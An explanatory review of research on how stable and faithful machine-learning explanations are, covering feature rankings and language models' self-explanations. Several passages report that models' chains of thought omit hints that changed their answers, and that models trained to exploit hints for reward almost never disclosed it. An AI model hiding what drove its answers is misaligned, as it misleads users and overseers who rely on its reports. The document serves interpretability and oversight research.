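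Four algorithms are too few to rule out a relationship. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, compared many more on 25 benchmark datasets. They randomly split each dataset into training and test data 100 times, trained models on each split, and measured how much the top of the feature rankings overlapped. Their main score averages the overlap of the top one, the top two and so on. For example, the rankings (savings, income, age) and (income, savings, age) differ in their top feature but share both of their top two and all of their top three, so they score (0 + 1 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67.

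Explanations were often unstable, and notably less stable than the predictions. On a DNA sequencing dataset, one method based on random forests scored over 0.9 for stability, while every other method scored below 0.3. More accurate methods did not generally have more stable explanations. The relationship between accuracy and stability was statistically significant in only two datasets, and in one of those it arose because the neural networks had almost no accuracy and almost no stability.

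How a model handles correlated features can affect the stability of its explanations without affecting its accuracy much. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also analysed an idealised case with two interchangeable features. Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another, so the feature it chooses first can get up to 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about five times. Random forests build their trees independently, so the two features get more nearly equal importance as the number of trees grows.

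### Why the two studies of tasks differ

Gan, Zikry and Allen also compared datasets while keeping the method the same, much as the brain study compared behaviours, but they found no significant relationship between accuracy and stability for any method.

The likely reason is that their datasets differed in much more than how predictable the outcome was. One had 4,088 genetic features for 71 samples, while another had 16 features for 13,611 beans. The brain study, by contrast, used the same children, features and sample sizes for every behaviour. With only about a dozen datasets for each type of prediction, the researchers could also have missed a moderate relationship after correcting for the number of tests. Their results are good evidence against using accuracy as a general substitute for stability, but weaker evidence against a link between the two across tasks that differ only in how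 much signal there is.

A third study, Liu and Udell's *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020), did find that more accurate models had more stable feature rankings on average. Liu and Udell deliberately lowered accuracy by training models on smaller and smaller parts of 25 datasets. They repeated each experiment 200 times on resampled data and compared the top ten features, giving most weight to the highest ranks.

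The experiment doesn't show that accuracy itself makes explanations stable, because a smaller sample both makes a model less accurate and directly makes importance scores noisier. It is better evidence for collecting more data than for choosing the most accurate model.

### Bias and variance

Chen and colleagues give a formula that helps to explain these results. Let f* be the true importance of the features in the process that produced the data, f the importance that a researcher estimates from one sample, and f̄ the average estimate over all possible samples. Then:

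E[‖f* − f‖²] = ‖f* − f̄‖² + E[‖f − f̄‖²]

The left side is the expected squared error in the importance scores. On the right, ‖f* − f̄‖² is the squared *bias*, where bias is how far the average estimate is from the true scores. The other term is the *variance*, which measures how much the estimates change from sample to sample. The formula comes from writing f* − f as (f* − f̄) − (f − f̄), squaring it, and taking the average. The cross term disappears because f − f̄ averages to zero.

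High retraining stability means low variance. The error can't be small if the variance is large, so stability is necessary for accurate importance scores. It isn't sufficient, because the bias may still be large.

For example, suppose the bank's model has only one feature, savings, with a variance of 1 and a true weight of 1. The bank's estimate of the weight is right on average but has a variance of 0.25 across samples. The bank can make the estimate more stable by multiplying it by a fixed factor below 1, which is roughly what ridge regression does.

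| Factor | Squared bias | Variance | Expected error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a single feature of variance 1, the expected error in the weight equals the model's excess prediction error. Reducing the factor from 1 to 0.8 makes the model more accurate and more stable. Reducing it further makes the model even more stable but less accurate. At zero, the explanation is perfectly stable but wrongly implies that savings don't matter. Chen and colleagues also describe this extreme case.

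Now suppose the bank collects four times as many records, or moves to a task where the noise in repayment has a quarter of the variance. The variance of the original estimate falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, and so does the prediction error. Accuracy and stability improve together because the data determine the weight more precisely.

Most of the evidence can be reconciled by looking at what each study compared. Comparing tasks or sample sizes changes how much can be learned from the data. When models are compared on one task, the data stay the same but the models differ in how they trade bias against variance, so a more accurate model may have more or less stable explanations. Chen and colleagues suggest that kernel ridge regression may have had more bias than linear ridge regression, which would explain why it was more stable but less accurate. They didn't measure the bias, because nobody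 knows the true importance of the brain features.

### Ensembles can improve both

Some changes to a model improve both accuracy and stability, even on a single task. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, which reduces variance without adding bias. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) found that ensembles predicted better than their individual members. Importance rankings were also more stable when they explained the ensemble than when they explained each member and averaged the results.

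They mainly studied a measure of importance called LOCO, which is how much a model's error grows when someone retrains it without the feature. Averaging the members' LOCO scores smooths out chance differences between them, but each score still reflects the errors of a single model. Averaging the predictions first removes some of those errors. If the errors come mainly from variance, explaining the ensemble multiplies the error in the importance score by

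ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

where B is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.55, so the error falls by almost half. In simulations with a known answer, averaging the members' scores sometimes gave a lower variance but a larger total error, because more bias remained.

The benefit depends on the explanation method. The ensemble predicted much better, but its permutation importance scores, which are computed by scrambling a feature without retraining the model, were barely more accurate. Explaining the ensemble with integrated gradients gives exactly the same scores as averaging its members' explanations.

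### Scores and rankings

A small error requires stable scores but not stable rankings, because two equally important features can swap places however precise the estimates are. The intraclass correlation has a similar weakness. It compares the changes in the scores with the differences between features, so if every feature mattered equally, it would be close to zero however small the errors were.

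Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict whether shipments of medicines went by air or by land and sea. They retrained each model 20 times on different splits of the data and compared its SHAP rankings across the runs.

Across all 47 features, logistic regression had the most stable ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 between retrainings. The two tree-based models were more accurate (about 87%, compared with 84%), but their correlations were only 0.76 to 0.79. Many features had almost no importance in these models, so the order of those features was mostly noise.

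The result reversed when the researchers looked only at the top five features. They scored each pair of top-five lists by dividing the number of features the lists shared by the number that appeared in either list. The tree-based models scored highest, averaging 0.76 and 0.80, while one neural network averaged 0.38. Two lists that share three of their five features score 3/7, or 0.43, so that network's lists typically shared fewer than three. For someone deciding which factors to investigate, the top five matter more than the order of the lowest-ranked features.

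### Do explanations follow predictions more closely in accurate models?

In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) instead studied whether a change in training that alters a model's prediction also alters its explanation. They used 30,000 small image classifiers, each with three layers and 4,970 parameters. Other researchers had trained the classifiers with randomly chosen settings, such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights).

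For each image, Karimi and colleagues measured how much a change of setting altered the prediction and the saliency map, then correlated the two changes. For comparison, they included an "explanation" that repeats the prediction, so its changes match the prediction's perfectly. For plain gradients and integrated gradients, the correlation was generally higher among more accurate networks, but still only moderate.

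However, a training setting can affect a saliency map both indirectly, by changing the prediction the map is supposed to explain, and directly, by changing the network's weights in a way that alters the map regardless of the prediction.

To separate these, the researchers shuffled the predictions and recomputed the maps for the shuffled predictions. Shuffling breaks the link between a network's settings and the prediction being explained, so the remaining correlation roughly reflects direct influence. They subtracted that remaining correlation from the original one to estimate how much influence passed through the prediction.

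In more accurate networks, this indirect influence fell further below the ideal, which is the value for an explanation that repeats the prediction. This is compatible with the rising correlation for gradients, because the original correlation includes both direct and indirect influence. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence was direct.

Karimi and colleagues find this worrying because people are more likely to use the accurate networks. But their ideal of an explanation that only repeats the prediction is debatable, since it would hide any differences in how accurate networks reach the same answer. The study shows that saliency maps depend on much more than the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the rest is noise or a correct description of the network. It also covers only one small architecture.

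### Choosing a model for one task

Practitioners usually compare several models on one task, and in that comparison accuracy is a weak predictor of stability. The strong correlations from the brain study are therefore easy to misapply. *Application of machine learning models on predicting the length of hospital stay*, a study of patients with fractures, found that models with an accuracy of about 0.7 to 0.8 gave very different importance scores. It cites earlier evidence that accuracy and the reliability of importance scores are highly correlated, and concludes that importance scores alone shouldn't guide clinical decisions unless accuracy is close to 100%.

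Caution about those scores is sensible, but the threshold isn't well supported. In the brain study, the correlation between predicted and actual cognitive scores averaged 0.25 at most, yet some importance scores had a stability of about 0.75. In the benchmark study, every method was over 90% accurate on datasets of frog calls, dry beans and authors' word counts, but some methods' explanations were much more stable than others'. The disagreement among the hospital models also doesn't show how stable each one is, because each might give the same scores every time it was retrained.

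It is better to measure stability directly by retraining each candidate model on different samples and recording which features stay near the top. Low accuracy in every reasonable model is still a useful warning, because the data may contain too little signal for a stable answer. When accuracy differs between models, Chen and colleagues suggest considering it alongside stability, since nobody can observe the error in the importance scores. In the bank's example with one weight, considering both would rule out multiplying by zero, which gives the most stable explanation and the worst predictions.

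## Do these tests work on explanations that language models give of themselves?

These tests only partly work on explanations that language models give of themselves. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring formula with a language model. The model reads an application, answers "refuse" and, when a clerk asks why, writes "because the applicant's debts are too high". The bank can still lower the debts on the form and see whether the answer changes, but the result is harder to interpret.

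A self-explanation, unlike a SHAP or LIME score, is not guaranteed to have any connection to what produced the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking for one may also affect the answer. A language model's answer can change when a comma is removed from the input, and its output also varies from run to run, so the same application may get a different answer and a different explanation the next day.

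A *post-hoc* self-explanation comes after the answer. A *chain of thought* is reasoning that the model writes before it answers, and *reasoning models* are language models trained to write long chains of thought. The model can use what it has written when it answers, which is a reason to expect a chain of thought to be more faithful than a post-hoc explanation, but the answer may still depend on something the chain leaves out.

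### Stability across wordings

Researchers test stability by asking a model for an explanation in several ways and comparing the results. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) uses three styles of prompt with models that judge whether two database records describe the same thing. ChatGPT-5's rankings of the important attributes agreed relatively well across prompts, but their average Kendall correlation was only about 0.6. This correlation is the share of attribute pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, 0.6 means that two rankings differed on the order of one pair in five, on average.

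A model may also give the same reason in different words, such as "debts" and "money owed". *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) avoids counting these as different by making the model use fixed feature names. The rankings were more reproducible this way than when the model could name features freely. But a fixed list can't include a reason the researcher didn't think of.

Another test changes what the surrounding text suggests while leaving the model's functional state alone. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated how aversive their situation was. Their ratings often fell after they used a tool called "reset_state", even though it changed nothing functional. Opus 4.5's average fell from 4.00 to 2.55. Wording can therefore influence what a model reports about itself, but rating discomfort is very different from explaining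 a decision such as refusing a loan.

As with other explanations, stability is weak evidence of fidelity. The bank's model might output debts as the reason for every refusal only because that reason is common in the text it learned from.

### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested fidelity by planting a cause and seeing whether the explanation mentioned it. The test has three steps:

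1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint, such as "Suggested answer is (A)", or after a series of worked examples in which the answer is always (A).
3. If the answer changes, read the chain of thought. If it doesn't mention the hint, it is unfaithful.

The hints changed many of the models' answers, but their explanations almost never mentioned this. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the models wrote detailed justifications even for wrong answers that the hint had led them to. In a trigonometry problem the paper describes, the hint was "the answer is 4". The model's written working looked like a calculation, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to choose an intermediate value of 0.8.

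*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) repeated the test on reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports the results in *Lie to Me*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so length is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Training that rewarded correct answers made the models slightly more likely to mention the hints at first, but further training didn't help. When models learned in training to exploit hints for rewards, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

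These rates vary a lot between models. Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found disclosure rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young thinks the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that final answers leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, someone who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint's influence.

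Small differences between models mean little, because it is hard to judge whether a passage "acknowledges" a hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Disclosure also depends on how extreme the planted reasoning is. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted reasoning into a model's chain of thought and then asked the model about its answer. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the planted reasoning in 35.3% of cases when it was plausible but only 5.1% when it was extreme. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 14.2% and 1.0%.

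A failed hint test shows that an explanation left out something that affected the answer. It doesn't show that the rest of the explanation is false, since other factors may also have influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A model may also be unable to detect that a hint affected it. In that case the omission might not be dishonest, but the explanation is still incomplete.

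Passing is also weak evidence, because a model that mentioned every hint, whether or not it affected the answer, would get a perfect disclosure rate. Mayne and colleagues add that newer models follow hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to judge.

### Self-consistency or fidelity?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that hint tests and others like them measure *self-consistency*, not fidelity, because they compare a model's outputs with one another without looking at how the model produced them.

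If the bank's model gives debts as the reason for its answers, but the answers stay the same whatever the debts are, something is wrong with the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore regard self-consistency as necessary for fidelity. They don't regard it as sufficient, because one process inside the model could produce the answer and another the explanation. The explanation could then be consistent with the answer without describing how the model produced it.

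When researchers ran the existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, the verdicts differed widely even for the same model and data. One reason is that the tests measure different things. For example, a test by Lanham and colleagues inserts a mistake into the chain of thought and counts the explanation as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. But a model that can answer correctly without written reasoning may sensibly ignore the mistake.

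Parcalabescu and Frank also propose their own measure, CC-SHAP. It uses SHAP to score how much each word of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of scores. They regard a match as another necessary condition for fidelity. This seems too strict. Suppose the bank's model truthfully writes "I ignored the applicant's age". The word "age" on the form contributes to the explanation but not to the answer, so a correct explanation would score lower.

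None of these tests can prove how a model reached its answer, but neither can comparing a surrogate's outputs with the model's. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant who wants to know whether paying off debts would help needs only an explanation that matches the model's behaviour. Someone who suspects that a model behaves well only during tests also needs to know how it reached its answers.

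### Using an explanation to predict other answers

*Simulatability* is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's outputs on other inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to free-text explanations. If a model answers that eagles can fly and gives the explanation "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

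This can happen even when every statement in the explanation is true. GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. When the researchers asked whether it would be hard to find pork belly there, it answered no.

Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 led people to predict the model's answer correctly about 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Chains of thought, which the model writes before it answers, were not substantially better than explanations written afterwards. How plausible people found an explanation did not correlate with how well it helped them predict the model's answers, so Chen, Zhong and colleagues warn that training models to write explanations people like may not make those explanations more accurate.

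A figure of 80% can be misleading by itself, because the observer might have guessed most of the answers anyway. Suppose the bank's language model refuses an applicant who rents and has a low income, high debts and no savings. It writes, "I refused only because the debts are too high." An observer predicts the model's answers to five altered applications, first without the explanation and then with it.

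| Change to the application | Guess without explanation | Guess with explanation | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low debts | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Average income | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Large savings | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Owns a home | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Low debts and average income | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The observer gets three right without the explanation and four with it. The explanation corrects two guesses and spoils one, because the model does take savings into account. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. To allow for how much room there was to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

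normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Here the score is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, so the explanation provided half of the possible improvement. A score of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction correct, and a negative score means it makes predictions less accurate.

### How much self-explanations help

Mayne and colleagues measured this for 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned rows from seven datasets into short descriptions, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. One dataset consisted of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare.

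For most datasets, the altered questions were other real rows that differed from the original in at most two features. This avoided strange artificial inputs and let the researchers test how features work together. They used 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset. Five other language models acted as observers, and the results are averages over the five.

Every model's explanations helped, with a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The table shows a smaller and a larger model from each family. The numbers in the Qwen and Gemma names are the models' sizes in billions of parameters. The last column is the share of cases in which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation.

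| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with it | Normalised gain | All observers wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
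| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Mayne and colleagues call the cases in the last column "highly misleading". In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

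That explanation was clearly false, but the column probably overstates how often explanations mislead. It includes every case where all the observers were wrong after reading the explanation, even any they would have got wrong without it.

The normalised gain also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse (−30.4%). It would be risky to conclude from the diabetes result that a model also explains its moral choices reliably.

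Randomness explains only part of the shortfall. If a model answers the same question differently on different runs, nobody can predict it perfectly. The researchers ran two models many times and calculated the best possible score for an observer who knew each model's most common answer. That score was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B, compared with an actual gain of 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9%.

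### Where the gain comes from

The explanations might have helped the observers without revealing anything special about the models. Without an explanation, the observers tended to assume that changing the question would change the answer. When a model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the observer. Reading the explanation cut this to between 12% and 20%. A sensible account of the first answer might reduce these errors no matter who wrote it.

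Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The substitutes worked nearly as well. For the Claude models, the normalised gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with substitutes. Across the five families, a model's own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

They take this difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, which is information about a model that outside observers don't have. The difference is consistent, so the models may well have some. But a different model that knew only the question and the answer could provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Readers therefore mostly learn from these explanations how *a* capable model might reasonably reach that answer.

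The explanations that models wrote for users also helped an observer more than their chains of thought did, at least for the Qwen models, even though the chains of thought were about five times as long. Only the explanations were written in response to a direct request for the important features.

### Do abler models explain themselves better?

Very weak models explain themselves badly, but above a fairly low level of ability, there is no clear trend between a model's ability and the quality of its explanations. In the Qwen 3 family, the gain rose with every increase in size. Among the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models, it didn't consistently rise with size. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest score of all, above GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

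Letting models reason for longer made little difference to how well they explained themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better at its highest reasoning setting than with no reasoning, and GPT-5.2 showed no trend. Parcalabescu and Frank had also found no clear relationship between model size and self-consistency, though they couldn't rule one out.

It is therefore unwise to trust an explanation more because it comes from a more capable model. Explanations may also help more capable observers less. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the weaker observers gained 11 or 12 percentage points from explanations, while the two strongest gained about 5 because they already predicted better without explanations.

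### The case against these tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues are much more doubtful that researchers can test the fidelity of self-explanations by altering inputs. They argue that such tests rely on the assumptions Jacovi and Goldberg identified, such as that similar decisions come from similar reasoning, and that language models violate them:

- A model can give different answers to exactly the same input, so one run before a change and one after it prove little.
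- A model may respond to a change in punctuation or phrasing, so deleting a word can change the answer for reasons that have nothing to do with what the word meant.
- A model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Some continue to label a review positive or negative after a tester has removed every word that expresses sentiment.

They add that odd-looking text can make a model refuse to answer, and that text written by language models may contain patterns that help a model pass the test.

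These are good reasons to distrust a simple deletion test, but several of the problems have remedies. Mayne and colleagues took most of their altered questions from real data and measured the effect of randomness for two models. For one of those models, they also tried three versions of the prompt, which gave similar gains of 26% to 30%. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion because, they say, it is rooted in fidelity and plausibility.

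The third objection may count against the explanation more than against the test. If a model says it called a review positive because of the word "wonderful", but still calls it positive after that word and every other sign of approval are removed, the explanation looks wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation.

They would rather judge self-explanations by *actionability*, or how well they help people make decisions. For example, a model could give a doctor the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the doctor could check that evidence without knowing how the model weighed it. This use is sensible and hardly depends on fidelity. But it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why the bank's model refused a loan. Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so tests of fidelity are still necessary when people want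 to know why a model made a decision.

### Behaviour in ordinary conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations with language models, a broader test than yes-or-no questions about tables of data. In their system, CHIVE, one model investigates another by editing the prompt and recording how often the behaviour still occurs.

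In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a short computer function called "randomNum(max, min)" and got the range of the function's results wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. The original names suggest a range, and the model apparently relied on them more than on the arithmetic.

These experiments can test whether models correctly report what influences their answers. Karvonen and colleagues showed two models their own answers to questions that included a hint and asked whether removing the hint would change the answer. Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time, whether or not the hint had mattered. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B usually answered no, even when the hint had mattered.

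They also tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same records of how one of them responds to edits, then asked both to predict how new edits would affect that model. They did this for each model in turn, and neither predicted its own responses better than the other model did.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, because they studied explanations in words from models without special training. Other researchers found an advantage with the same pair of small models in a simpler test with hints, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their own result differs. The evidence that models have special access to their own reasons is mixed, and the effects found in explanations are small.

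### Training models to explain themselves

If models don't explain themselves well by default, developers could train them to. Nobody has correct explanations to train on, so researchers use the tests instead.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to name the most important word in a text. To find that word, they removed one word at a time and chose the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. They counted an explanation as faithful if removing the word it named changed the answer.

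On tweets labelled positive or negative, the smaller model's score rose from 12% to 30%, and the larger one's from 14% to 26%. These scores are close to the best possible. With only two labels, if removing the most influential word doesn't change the answer, removing any other single word won't either. On a sample of the training tweets, removing the most influential word changed the answer only 34% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger.

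Training models to name the influential word in a text also made them better at rewriting the text to reverse their answers. This is encouraging, but both skills depend on finding that word. The training data and the test also both rely on removing words, so the gains show that the models learned to predict the effects of removing words, but not that they would be any better at explaining a decision that depends on several facts together.

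Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. They added text to a question, such as the word "secretly" or the remark "My teacher believes the answer is A". They rewarded the model for mentioning the added text in its explanation if that text had changed its answer, and for leaving it out if it hadn't.

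Their score is the correlation between whether an insertion changes the model's answer and whether the explanation mentions it. A model that always or never mentions the insertion scores zero, which fixes the main weakness of earlier hint tests. If half of the insertions change the answer, and the model mentions 80% of those and 20% of the rest, the correlation is 0.6.

Scores rose from near zero to between 0.40 and 0.66, and to as much as 0.69 on datasets not used for training. Training on one kind of insertion helped much less with another kind. A Llama model trained on random words scored 0.178 on remarks about what someone believed, and training on the remarks didn't help with random words.

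Cheah and colleagues also trained models simply to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this, but when asked for an explanation, they often still wrote that the word had no effect. Being able to detect an influence didn't make them disclose it. (The paper gives identical scores for detecting the remarks and for disclosing them, which may be a reporting error.)

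Cheah and colleagues measured success against labels of which insertions mattered, and they made those labels by running each model before training. If training changed the model's answers, some of the labels would have become wrong. They accept that part of the improvement may come from the model's decisions shifting to fit the old labels.

### Does training on a test weaken it?

A trained model can learn to do whatever a test rewards without getting better at explaining itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on CHIVE's written explanations, then asked it why it had agreed with an opinion in the prompt. In cases where the opinion had changed its answer, the model cited the opinion as the reason only 1% of the time before training and 84% of the time after. A test that counts only disclosures would score this as a huge improvement. But the trained model also cited the opinion in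 82% of the cases where the opinion had made no difference, so it had mostly learned to cite the opinion whether or not it mattered.

The larger Qwen model did better. Its explanations attributed the answer to the opinion in 61% of the cases where the opinion mattered and 31% of those where it didn't. But the trained explanations helped only weak observers predict behaviour in other conversations, and misled strong ones. This was because the explanations contained specific claims about what would change the answer, and these were often wrong.

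Training on yes-or-no predictions worked better. Without seeing any examples with planted hints, Qwen3-8B learned to say that removing the opinion would change its answer in 82% of the cases where this was true and only 9% of the cases where it wasn't. This is good evidence of a real improvement, because the model hadn't trained on this kind of question. Gains on one kind of question don't always carry over to others. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on questions with hints but only 2 on more general questions.

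Simulatability can also be a training objective, as in *Self-CTRL* (2026). The paper gives the example of a model that writes, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'." If true, this is an excellent explanation and useful to anyone monitoring the model, even though the policy is bad. But if training can change the model's behaviour as well as its explanations, the simulatability score may rise because the behaviour has become simpler to describe. The explanation would then be accurate, but someone would still have to check that the model makes good decisions.

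*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) treats all existing measures as proxies and recommends using several, since a gain on one may not carry over to the others. For a trained model, the most informative test is one that wasn't used in the training. If the bank has trained its model to report when a hint changed its answer, it should check the explanations another way, for example by using them to predict the model's decisions on real applications.
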